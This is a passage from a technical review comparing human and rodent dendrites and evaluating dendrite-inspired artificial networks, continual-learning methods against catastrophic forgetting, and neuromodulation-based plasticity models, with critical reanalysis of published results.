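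An earlier preprint by the team, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), traces the difference mainly to the area and branching of human dendrites and to their NMDA receptors. The simulated cells' names label their dendrites as passive, so the scores probably leave out the calcium spikes that Gidon found. A caption in a press article about the paper, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), equates one human neuron's abilities with those of a deep network. This claims more than the scores show, for the same reasons as with the seven layers.

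Human and rodent neurons also differ in ways that do not depend on this score. The figures below are for pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. The dendrite lengths come from the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, and the rest come from Shapira and colleagues.

| Property | Human | Rodent |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of dendrites | 11.6 mm | 5.5 mm |
| NMDA spikes that can occur independently at once (model) | about 25 | 14 |
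| Speed of incoming signals along the main dendrite | 0.9 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Fastest input changes that the cell's spikes can follow | 400–600 Hz | 100–200 Hz |

Shapira and colleagues attribute much of the extra speed to the electrical load of large dendrites, which makes the voltage in the rest of the cell change faster. They also report a calculation, based on the numbers of synapses and independent compartments, that gives the human cells about ten times the memory capacity of the rodent ones. This capacity is theoretical, and nobody has shown that people use it.

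A comparison with rats cannot show which features are special to humans, because the human tissue came from operations for epilepsy or tumours and other mammals also have cortical neurons with large dendrites. Dendrites also influence which cells connect. *Of mice and men*, a computational reconstruction of cortical layers 2 and 3, finds more complex networks among human pyramidal cells than among mouse ones, although the human cells are less densely packed. It attributes this complexity partly to the dense branching of the human cells' dendrites near the cell body. An artificial network needs neither dendrites nor different cell types to guide its wiring.

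### Building dendrites into an artificial network

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, tested whether a dendritic layout helps a network learn. The results given here come from their September 2024 preprint. *Nature Communications* published the study in January 2025 (FORTH, *Artificial Neural Networks with Dendrites*, 2025).

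Their network has a layer of dendrites, a layer of cell bodies and an output layer. Each dendrite is a point neuron with 16 inputs, and it sends its output to only one cell body. If a cell body has K dendrites with outputs d₁ to d_K, it computes

s = f(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_K d_K + b)

where the weights c represent the cables between the dendrites and the cell body. Unlike the units of Wu and colleagues, the cell body applies a nonlinear function of its own.

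This layout removes most of the weights. A dense network connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. With a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels) as input, 512 units in the first hidden layer and 64 in the second, it needs 784 × 512 + 512 × 64 = 434,176 weights, leaving out biases and the output layer. In the dendritic network, the 512 first-layer units are dendrites with 16 inputs and one outgoing connection each, so it needs 512 × 16 + 512 = 8,704 weights, about a fiftieth as many.

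Chavlis and Poirazi chose each dendrite's 16 pixels in three ways. They picked them at random from the whole image, took a 4 × 4 patch at a random position, or placed the patches of all the dendrites on one cell body near one another. In a fourth version, every dendrite received the whole image. The best test accuracies across all network sizes were, in per cent:

| Images | Dense network | Dendrites with 16 inputs (best version) | Dendrites with all inputs |
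|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 83.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 49.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

On four of the five datasets, the dendritic networks with 16 inputs per dendrite gained a point or less in accuracy. Their larger advantage was that they matched the dense networks' best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

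That ratio depends on which dense network is used as the target. On the clothing images, the most accurate dense network had hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units, or about 2.7 million weights, while the one with the lowest loss had layers of 512 and 256, or about 530,000 weights. If a much smaller dense network comes within a fraction of a percentage point of the best accuracy, requiring an exact match exaggerates the saving in weights.

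The large dense networks also overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Chavlis and Poirazi tried standard remedies, such as stopping training early and randomly switching off units during training, but these helped less than the dendritic layout did.

### Sparsity as a rival explanation

Since each dendrite is a point neuron, the design is an ordinary network with most of its connections missing, and any sparse network might have the same advantages. To test this, Chavlis and Poirazi built dense networks whose first layer sampled the image in the same restricted ways, and sparse networks with random connections between the hidden layers.

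Restricted sampling made the dense networks more efficient, but the dendritic networks still did better. The dendritic networks also outperformed random sparse networks with the same sampling, but by a smaller margin, and some of the sparse networks came close. Much of the gain therefore comes from sparse connections and local sampling, and a smaller part from the tree-like arrangement.

Even the remaining advantage may have a simple cause. If 512 connections run at random from 512 first-layer units to 64 second-layer units, about 37% of the first-layer units will have no outgoing connection, and their input weights will be useless. A tree avoids this waste by giving every dendrite exactly one outgoing connection, but any other rule that shared the connections out evenly would avoid it too.

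Other studies differ on how much the arrangement of sparse connections matters. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) compares eight ways of distributing connections among units and finds no significant differences in accuracy on handwritten digits. *Neuro-inspired Ensemble-to-Ensemble Communication Primitives for Sparse and Efficient ANNs* (2025) reports higher accuracy on image datasets when groups of units connect mainly to matching groups in the next layer, a pattern based on the visual cortex. Classifying handwritten digits may be too easy to reveal a difference.

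Wu, Poirazi and colleagues tested the branches' nonlinearity separately from sparsity. They removed 85% of the weights from both kinds of network, repeated their matched comparison, and got the same result. They think sparse connections were probably the main source of the extra learning capacity that earlier studies had credited to dendrites.

### Dividing weights by the number of inputs

Real dendrites suggest another improvement to sparse networks. A larger dendrite has room for more synapses, but it also leaks more current, so each synapse has less effect on the cell body. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, turned this into a rule for artificial units:

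w = s · v / n

Here n is the number of inputs to the unit, v is the list of weights that training adjusts, w is the list of weights the unit uses, and s is a scale shared by the whole network. The rule also slows learning in units with many inputs. For the same gradient with respect to w, training changes v a tenth as much in a unit with 100 inputs as in a unit with 10.

Bird and colleagues tried the rule in networks with 30, 100 or 300 hidden units, each connected to about a fifth of the pixels. After every pass through the training data, they replaced the weakest 15% of connections with new random ones. Networks with the rule learned faster and classified new images of digits and clothing more accurately than networks without it. The rule also helped in networks with two or three sparse layers, and it worked better than a common method that divides weights by their overall size.

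New connections had random weights with a standard deviation of 1, however many inputs a unit had. Engineers usually give units with more inputs smaller starting weights, so the rule may partly have corrected for poorly scaled starting weights. The rule also works on point neurons, so although dendrites inspired it, a network doesn't need them to use it.

### More elaborate trees

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) compares branched units with point neurons that have the same number of connections. It also tests two ways of combining excitation E and inhibition I. In the additive version, an outermost branch computes E − I before applying its activation function. In the shunting version, which is closer to a real membrane, it computes E/(1 + E + I), so inhibition divides the response.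 With E = 2, raising I from 0 to 3 halves the result from 0.67 to 0.33.

On CIFAR-10, neurons with dendritic trees outperformed point neurons when there were few neurons with a limited number of connections. The advantage shrank as the number of neurons grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections each, it was small for additive units and unclear for shunting ones. The team then arranged 120 compartments per neuron into trees with one to four levels of branching, keeping the number of parameters fixed. The added complexity of deeper trees did not improve performance on clean images, and deeper additive trees did clearly worse than shallower ones.

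A network can also have branches that it hardly uses. Safaai and colleagues took two four-level trees with similar accuracy, one shunting and one additive, and replaced the output of every outermost branch with its average over the training images. Accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points in the shunting network but by only 1.2 in the additive one.

### Noise and one class at a time

Chavlis and Poirazi expected dendrites to help more on harder tasks, so they added random noise to the clothing images. All the networks got worse, but the dendritic networks' scores worsened more slowly. These were efficiency scores, which combine performance with the logarithm of the number of parameters times the number of training passes. If that logarithm is 5 for a small network and 7 for a large one, the large network's loss counts 1.4 times as much, so the same rise in loss looks steeper. Its accuracy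 counts 1.4 times less, so the same fall in accuracy looks gentler. The accuracy scores are therefore better evidence that the dendritic networks handled noise well.

Safaai and colleagues, however, found that point neurons were substantially more accurate than dendritic ones under strong noise when both had the same number of connections. They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy ones, and the result held for both additive and shunting units. Averaging is a likely explanation. When a unit sums n inputs with independent noise, the signal can grow as n while the noise grows only as √n. Pooling 3,000 inputs instead of 50 can therefore raise the signal-to-noise ratio almost eightfold before the nonlinear function distorts the sum. Spreading 6,000 connections over two shunting compartments rather than 120 raised accuracy under strong noise by 13.9 points.

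In another test, Chavlis and Poirazi trained networks on batches that each contained only one class of clothing, cycling through all the classes 50 times. The dendritic networks reached 57% to 60% accuracy, against 28% for the dense network. But training returned to every class repeatedly, so the test does not show that dendrites help a network stay accurate on a class after training on it stops. The dense network's loss was 313, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.3. This suggests that its training had become unstable, and smaller training steps might have helped. In both this test and the noise test, Chavlis and Poirazi compared the dendritic networks only with dense ones, so sparsity could explain either result.

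### Larger images and convolutional networks

The dendritic networks reach 57% to 60% on CIFAR-10, far below the 94.2% that Pei and colleagues report for an ordinary ResNet18. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, so it already samples locally. Each of its filters covers a small patch and applies the same weights at every position in the image. For a greyscale image, thirty-two filters of 4 × 4 pixels need 512 weights, while 512 dendrites with separate patches of the same size need 8,192. A convolutional network can also recognise a feature in a new position without learning it again. The dense networks that Chavlis and Poirazi used for comparison lack both advantages.

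Wu and colleagues found dendritic units no better than point neurons in versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. They reached similar conclusions with transformers and speech recognition networks. Adding dendrites to a network that already samples locally may reduce communication between its layers, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to learn better.

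Safaai and colleagues also tested dendritic neurons on ImageNet, using AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They kept its convolutional layers and replaced two dense layers with 4,096 dendritic neurons and 820 inhibitory ones. With about 1.4 million weights left in the replacement after training, shunting units were 1.3 points more accurate than a sparse network of point neurons. However, the dendritic network's connections were selected from a larger set of candidates during training, and all the replacements were less accurate than the original AlexNet. Removing weights from AlexNet's own dense layers and retraining them gave about the same accuracy as the dendritic version with a similar number of active weights.

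## Can dendrites and gating stop a network from forgetting?

In a strict test of forgetting, researchers train a network on a task, never return to that task in later training, and then measure how much of the skill is left. Chavlis and Poirazi's test, which presented one class of clothing at a time, did not follow this procedure.

### How new learning overwrites old

Forgetting can occur even in a single linear unit with two inputs, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose task A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, and training on it has produced weights of (0.5, 0.5). Task B requires an output of 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, so training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The output for task A then falls from 1 to 0.5.

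Weights of (0, 1) solve both tasks, and training on A and B in alternation would find them, so the unit has enough capacity for both. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) makes the same point about deep networks, which can learn interleaved tasks that they forget when the tasks come one after another. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But within a few years, experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, and by Roger Ratcliff, showed drastic forgetting after only a little new training.

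One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli proposed a method of this kind, Synaptic Intelligence, in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). It adds a penalty to the loss L on the new task:

L + c · [Ω₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + Ω₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …]

Here w* is a weight's value at the end of the previous task, Ω estimates how much that weight helped lower the loss on earlier tasks, and c sets the strength of the penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a similar method, elastic weight consolidation, which estimates each weight's importance differently.

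In the two-weight example, a penalty of the right strength stops w₁ at 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.25 on each task. It does not lead to the perfect solution, because it applies to each weight separately and does not push w₂ up as w₁ falls. A stronger penalty would preserve more of task A but leave a larger error on task B.

Another remedy is to use different weights for different tasks. Some neuroscientists think that dendritic branches do this in the brain.

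### Separate branches for separate skills

In 2015 Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan of New York University imaged dendrites in mice that were learning to run forwards and backwards on a treadmill. Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning Reveals How the Brain Encodes* reports that the two skills produced calcium spikes in completely separate branches, and that these spikes changed the strength of synapses. When the researchers switched off one type of cell, the pattern broke down and the mice lost what they had just learned.

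The researchers switched off SST cells, the inhibitory type that mostly targets dendrites. Without them, the two skills often caused spikes on the same branches, and learning one skill weakened synapses that the other had strengthened. This is unusually direct evidence that one cell type protects memories by controlling where learning changes another type's synapses.

Other recordings suggest that branches rarely act alone. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, imaged 70 branches of 14 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Less than 3% of calcium signals appeared in one branch but not in another of the same cell. Most of those were so weak that a slightly more sensitive detection threshold removed them from the count. But these mice were watching moving patterns or running freely, not learning two conflicting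 skills, so the study does not directly contradict Cichon and Gan.

Kastellakis, Tasciotti and colleagues propose in *The dendritic engram* (2023) that the branch is the basic unit of memory, but they acknowledge that most imaging studies find activity in dendrites and cell bodies highly correlated during behaviour. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear difference between the two during motor learning. The team trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved the spouts so that the mice had to learn new tongue movements. Activity in the outermost dendrites mainly followed the sounds, while activity in the cell bodies also followed the timing of the movement. The team imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days and compared whole populations, so the results do not show whether a single neuron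 keeps two skills on different branches.

### Scaling a unit by its context

Iyer and colleagues' unit, which scales its weighted sum according to context, computes

y = (w·x + b) × σ(maxⱼ uⱼ·c)

Here c is a list of numbers that represents the context. Each dendritic segment j has its own weights uⱼ and computes uⱼ·c. The unit takes the strongest response, and the S-shaped function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

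Suppose the weighted sum is 2 and the unit has two segments, whose responses are 1 and −4. The maximum is 1, so the unit multiplies the sum by σ(1), or 0.73, and outputs 1.46. The second segment's response has no effect, which makes it hard for any segment to switch the unit off. In their experiments, Iyer and colleagues therefore selected the response with the largest absolute value and kept its sign. With that rule, the unit multiplies by σ(−4), or 0.018, and the output falls to 0.036.

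Next, each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, which imitates inhibition between neighbouring neurons. A unit that the context has scaled down is usually set to zero, so each context tends to activate its own small set of units.

This also limits which weights change, since gradient descent changes a weight only if the units at both ends are active. In the network that Iyer and colleagues used for digits, each hidden layer had 2,048 units and kept only 5% active, or about 102. A single image therefore changes about 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the weights between the two hidden layers. Within each active unit, only the selected segment changes. A whole task changes more weights than one image, since different images activate different units, but tasks that share few active units change mostly different weights.

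### Ten robot tasks

Iyer and colleagues first tested these units on a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a peg in a hole. The context was a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. An ordinary network received the same list as part of its input.

The network with dendrites succeeded in 87.5% of attempts and the ordinary network in 76.6%, averaged over ten training runs. The largest gain was in picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, where success rose from 17.3% to 47.7%. Size does not explain the difference, because the ordinary network had slightly more weights, and an even larger ordinary network scored only 73.1%. Results varied widely between runs. When the researchers repeated training five times from each starting point and kept only the best run, the network with dendrites scored 95.6% and the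 ordinary one 88.2%.

Training interleaved the ten tasks, so the experiment tested interference between tasks learned together, not forgetting. The two networks also differed in more than their dendrites, since the ordinary one had dense connections and no step that kept only the most active units.

A further experiment suggests that the branches contributed little. With one segment per unit instead of ten, the network still succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, keeping 9.0 of its 10.9 points of advantage. Because the context contains a single 1, a lone segment's response is one of its ten weights. Each unit therefore has one learned multiplier per task, with no branches to choose between.

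### A hundred ways to shuffle the same digits

Iyer and colleagues tested forgetting with permuted MNIST, a common benchmark. Every task uses the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed way. The network learns to identify the digits in one arrangement at a time and is tested on all the arrangements at the end. All tasks share the same ten output units, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

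The context for each task was the average of its training images. During testing, the system compared each image with the stored averages and used the closest one as the context, without being given a task label. Accuracy was 94.6% after 10 tasks and 81.4% after 100. With Synaptic Intelligence added, these figures rose to 97.2% and 91.6%, but the combined network also trained for 20 passes through each task's data instead of 3.

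The closest earlier method was context-dependent gating. In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) gave each task a fixed, randomly chosen set of active units and switched off the rest. The table shows Iyer and colleagues' results beside those of Masse and colleagues. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* also reports some of Masse and colleagues' results.

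| Method | Accuracy after 100 tasks | Task during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent gating | about 61% | Supplied |
| Active dendrites | 81.4% | Inferred from the image |
| Synaptic Intelligence | about 82% | Not used |
| Active dendrites with Synaptic Intelligence | 91.6% | Inferred from the image |
| Context-dependent gating with Synaptic Intelligence | about 95% | Supplied |

Synaptic Intelligence alone did about as well as active dendrites alone, although it uses ordinary point neurons and no context signal. Pagkalos, Makarov and Poirazi (2023), in *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*, count it among the algorithms inspired by research on dendrites, citing Cichon and Gan's work on mice. Even if they are right, a network does not need dendrites to use it.

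Gating and Synaptic Intelligence work well together because gating reduces the number of tasks that compete for each weight, and Synaptic Intelligence protects the weights that tasks still share. If each task uses a random fifth of the units, each unit serves about 20 of 100 tasks, so with gating alone the later tasks overwrite the earlier ones. With Synaptic Intelligence alone, all 100 tasks compete for every weight. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) also finds that gating is uncompetitive alone but better than the alternatives when combined with Synaptic Intelligence.

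### Dendrites, sparsity or knowing the task?

Iyer and colleagues tested dendrites and sparse activity separately and together. Networks with only one of the two did better than chance on the digits, but networks with both did much better. Letting more units stay active caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Changing the number of segments mattered far less. For 100 tasks, accuracy was 78.5% with 10 segments per unit and 81.4% with 100.

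They also point out that the dendrites are replaceable. Each task has one fixed context, so after training the segments contribute only a fixed multiplier for each unit in each task. The network could store those multipliers in a table or learn them directly, which would reduce the 100-task network from 324 million parameters to 3.4 million. The researchers kept the segments because dendrites could handle contexts that change from one input to the next, though this benchmark doesn't include such contexts.

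The remaining ingredients are sparse activity and a signal that identifies the task, and the benchmark makes that signal very easy to obtain. Handwritten digits are bright near the centre and black at the edges. Each task shuffles the pixels differently, which scatters the bright ones to different places, so an image usually looks much more like its own task's average image than any other task's. If one task were to sort unshuffled digits into odd and even, and another to sort the same images into high and low, the two averages would be identical and could not identify the task.

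When the task is easy to identify, as it is here, the right baseline is a separate ordinary network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues note that such a system forgets nothing. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters and typically classifies about 97% of digits correctly. Shuffling the pixels doesn't affect this, because the network is fully connected. A hundred such networks would need about 8 million parameters, and the stored averages could select the right one for each image. This system should easily beat 81.4%, with a fraction of the parameters that the dendritic network used in training.

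The ordinary networks in the digit experiments, unlike those in the robot experiment, received no context, so they are not a fair comparison. Pes, Luiken and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with spiking units in *Active Dendrites Enable Efficient Continual Learning in Time-To-First-Spike Neural Networks*. Their network learned to tell apart the two digits in each of five pairs, one pair after another. Each unit had one "segment" per task, a single number that delayed its spike. The network reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with about 69% for a network without dendrites and 97% for one that trained on all the pairs together. Only the network with dendrites received the task's label.

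Iyer and colleagues also trained a version that received no task labels, even during training. It decided whether each new batch of images matched an earlier task, and reached 76.9% on 100 tasks. This problem is harder, but the method assumed that every batch came from a single task, and it stored earlier training images for comparison, which a system could instead train on again. Gates can also learn to switch without task labels. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, a network learned to alternate between two labellings of the same digits.

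None of these networks is heterogeneous, since the units within a layer differ only in their weights. The results support using sparse, context-dependent activity to reduce forgetting, which a designer can add to a network of identical units.

### Replay and adapters

Replay, the most direct alternative, mixes examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. In the two-weight example, it would reach the solution that the penalty missed. *Brain-inspired replay* used a network that generates imitations of old data, and found that fairly small amounts of "good enough" replay prevented forgetting on simpler problems.

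Full replay retrains a system on every earlier task each time it meets a new one, so learning 100 tasks takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tasks' worth of training. If the system instead adds only one task's worth of training on a mix of examples from earlier tasks each time, the total falls to about 200, but each old task gets very little practice by the end.

Engineers often adapt large language models with low-rank adapters, which replace a weight matrix W with W + BA and train only the thin matrices B and A, leaving W unchanged. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, B and A with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 weights in total. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so using a separate adapter for each task prevents forgetting in the same way as using a separate network, but with far fewer additional weights. The system still has to choose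 the right adapter. Training a single adapter on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, as in any other network.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has trained on many tasks can become worse at learning new ones, so preventing forgetting is not enough for continual learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In one test, they trained networks on a long series of permuted-digit tasks. Every arrangement of the pixels is equally hard for a fully connected network, so one that kept its ability to learn would do as well on late tasks as on early ones. Standard networks got steadily worse, and in experiments with photographs they eventually learned no better than a shallow network.

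Active dendrites and Synaptic Intelligence were not designed for this problem, and a penalty that holds weights in place may make it worse. Dohare and colleagues' solution, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is. At intervals it gives a very small fraction of the least useful units new random input weights. It sets their output weights to zero so that the change does not disturb the network's current outputs.

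Dohare and colleagues describe continual backpropagation as continually injecting diversity into the network. They mean diversity in the weights, so their result doesn't show whether a network would also benefit from having different kinds of units. Continual backpropagation also doesn't protect old skills, so a network that must keep learning without forgetting would have to combine it with replay or another method.

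### Continual learning in large models

Large language models have mostly avoided the problem of forgetting. Developers train them on a mixture of many kinds of text, which interleaves the tasks, and the finished model can use new information in its input without changing its weights. Van de Ven and colleagues observed in 2024 that when companies had new data, they tended to retrain whole networks from scratch despite the cost, because continuing to train an existing network often gave unsatisfactory results, even on old and new data together.

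In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a different approach, Nested Learning, in which parts of a model update at different rates. Their test model, Hope, does this with a series of memory blocks. If one block updates at every step and another once every thousand steps, the fast block can store new information right away, while the slow one changes only in response to evidence accumulated over many steps. Google reported that Hope predicted text better than standard transformers of similar size and was better than several recent alternatives at finding details in long passages. Those tests mostly measure how well a model uses the text it is given, which is easier than keeping hundreds of skills through years of further training.

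Of the methods in this section, Nested Learning comes closest to built-in diversity, because it assigns different update rates to its blocks in advance. But these rates vary between blocks, not between neighbouring units, and they control how fast weights change rather than how fast a unit's response fades. Showing that the mixture of rates helps would require Hope to outperform the same model with one well-chosen rate for all blocks.

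## What does neuromodulation add?

Google fixed the update rates of Hope's blocks in advance. But brains can change their learning rate from moment to moment, partly through neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which often reach many neurons at once.

A neuromodulator can change a neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input), its excitability (how readily it fires) or how fast its synapses change. The effect depends on which receptors the neuron has. Allen Institute's *Hundreds of small molecules known as neuromodulators might influence how we learn* (2021) explains that different types of neuron have different receptors. Many neuromodulators are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* infers from gene expression that neurons in the cortex use neuropeptides to signal to one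 another, in addition to signaling through synapses.

Receptors allow one widely released chemical to affect two populations differently, as the cue must in Beiran and colleagues' context task.

### Scaling activity and scaling learning

Modellers usually represent a neuromodulator as a number m, which can enter a unit's equations in two places:

y = f(m × w·x)

Δw = m × pre × post

In the first equation, m is a gain that multiplies the unit's weighted sum without changing the weights. If f is tanh, raising m from 0.5 to 2 roughly triples the response to a weighted sum of 0.5, from 0.24 to 0.76. The response to a sum of 2 rises by less than a third, from 0.76 to 1.00, because tanh levels off. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes a recurrent network that had to classify a picture as it gradually changed from a plane into a shark. Higher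 gain made the network switch more easily from one answer to the other.

In the second equation, m scales the change in a weight, while pre and post are the activities of the neurons before and after the synapse. If pre is 1 and post is 0.5, an m of 0.2 strengthens the synapse by 0.1, an m of −0.2 weakens it by 0.1, and an m of 0 leaves it unchanged. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* gives the general form, in which the change can be any function of the three factors. Because rewards often arrive late, many models give each synapse an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity that m can convert into a lasting change. In animals, dopamine can trigger this conversion up to about a second after the activity.

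The two effects are hard to separate because a unit that m silences also stops learning under most learning rules. *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* (2025) proposes one principle that covers both.

### A network that controls its own plasticity

Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, let a network compute m for itself. Each connection has an effective weight of w + α × H, where H changes as the network runs:

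H ← H + M × pre × post

The signal M comes from one of the network's own units, α sets how much H can affect the weight, and H stays between −1 and 1. Gradient descent trains w and α over many episodes, while H starts each episode at zero and changes within it. The training is similar to evolution shaping a species, and the changes in H are similar to synapses changing during an animal's life. Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5 and H is 0. If pre is 1, post is 0.8 and M is 0.5, H rises to 0.4 and the effective weight doubles to 0.4.

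In one task, each episode of about 15 trials introduced four random patterns, one of which was the target. On each trial, the network saw two patterns and had to report whether the target was among them, with only rewards and penalties as guidance. Networks with modulated plasticity learned the task, while those with unmodulated plasticity or none failed. The modulated networks also collected more reward than unmodulated plastic ones in a maze with a hidden goal. But the networks without plasticity were simple recurrent ones, so the experiments don't show that an LSTM would have failed.

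The language test did use LSTMs. All four versions below had 4.8 million parameters, and Miconi and colleagues searched equally hard for good settings for each:

| Version of the LSTM | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 104.26 |
| Unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 |
| Modulated plasticity | 102.65 |
| Modulated plasticity with eligibility traces | 102.48 |

Modulation accounts for most of the improvement, but the total is only 1.7%. In a model with 24.2 million parameters, perplexity also fell by 1.7%, from 62.48 to 61.44. In Mahto and colleagues' study, a standard LSTM of almost the same design scored 61.40 on the same text, so ordinary differences in training can matter as much as modulation did.

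These networks have some built-in diversity, because α differs between connections or, in the larger model, between neurons. Miconi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which plasticity that varied in this way worked better than uniform plasticity. In the language models, they gave each layer one modulating unit. In early trials, this worked better than using one for the whole network or one for every LSTM unit.

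### Six hundred characters in a row

In *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020), Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues used the other form of modulation to reduce forgetting. Their system, ANML, has two networks that receive the same image. One classifies it, and the other multiplies each of the classifier's features by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the image. Unlike context-dependent gating, ANML learns these gates and needs no task label.

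The researchers trained ANML by meta-learning, which optimises a system's ability to learn. In an inner loop, the classifier learned one handwritten character from 20 images. An outer loop then adjusted the starting weights of both networks so that the next round of learning would interfere less with recognition of older characters. After training on 963 characters, ANML had to learn 600 new ones in sequence, from 15 images of each. It processed each image once and updated only the classifier's last layer.

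At the end, ANML correctly identified 63.8% of new images of the 600 characters, compared with about 0.2% for guessing. When the training images came in random order, so that forgetting was not a problem, it reached 71%. An earlier meta-learning method, OML, scored 18.2%, or 44.2% when it also changed only its last layer. The gates reduced the share of active features from 52.8% to 5.9%. Sparsity alone does not explain the result, because OML's features were even sparser, at 3.9%.

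Three years later, a team that included several of ANML's creators found that the gates were unnecessary. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) rebuilt ANML and got 67%. A version without the modulating network also scored 67%, with fewer parameters.

ANML's accuracy depended on a step that had seemed a minor detail. Before each inner loop, it reset the output weights for the next character to new random values. Without this reset, accuracy fell to about 42%, even with meta-learning. Frati and colleagues suggest that repeated resets push the earlier layers towards features that a new classifier can quickly learn to use, as the final test requires. OML used resets too, so ANML's lead over it probably came from other differences in architecture and training.

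ANML is therefore no longer good evidence that neuromodulation prevents forgetting. The decisive test was to remove the gates and keep everything else, because a comparison with an older method is not enough to show that the gates prevent forgetting.

### Modulation as a gate on memory

In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024), Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues built a recurrent network whose connections are the sum of a few simple components, as in Beiran and colleagues' models. A smaller, slower network multiplies each component by a signal between 0 and 1.

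In a simplified linear version, the activity in each component decays with an effective time constant of τ/(1 − s). This is the same formula as for a leaky unit that feeds back on itself, except that s can change at any moment. Written in discrete steps, the rule becomes

new state = s × old state + input

An LSTM's forget gate does the same thing. Costacurta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the modulated network's behaviour.

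They compared the two designs on small tasks, using networks with the same number of parameters. One task was to measure the time between two cues and later reproduce it. Both designs learned the intervals they trained on, but the modulated network was more accurate on intervals longer or shorter than those. In another task, the network received a position and then 25 numbers, and had to return the number at that position. The modulated network and the LSTM could do this, while recurrent networks without gates mostly failed. The modulated network also learned the last of four related tasks by retraining only its modulating part, and did about as well as a partly retrained LSTM.

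Modulation thus gave a clear advantage over ungated networks, but it gave one over the LSTM only on the timing task. The largest networks had only about 100 main units. *Gated recurrent neural networks as a framework for studying neuromodulation*, a 2026 conference abstract by other researchers, uses artificial gates to model neuropeptides and finds that the gates increase a network's memory capacity.

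### Learning signals for different cell types

None of these networks has modulators that act differently on different cell types. *Deep learning frameworks for modeling how neural circuits learn* (Liu, 2024) presents a 2021 model that includes such modulators. The model addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each synapse contributed to an error.

In a recurrent network, a change to one synapse can affect the output through long chains of other neurons. Backpropagation through time follows all these chains and gives the exact gradient, but no known mechanism could deliver so much information to each synapse in a brain. A simpler rule, e-prop, multiplies a synapse's eligibility trace by an error signal that reaches its neuron directly. Neurons that don't connect to the output receive no such signal, so their incoming synapses don't change.

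Liu and colleagues added a local signal:

Δw ∝ (direct error signal + local modulators) × eligibility trace

Each neuron that receives an error signal releases a modulator in proportion to its contribution to the error. The neurons that send it input detect the modulator, which signals how their activity affected the output through that neuron.

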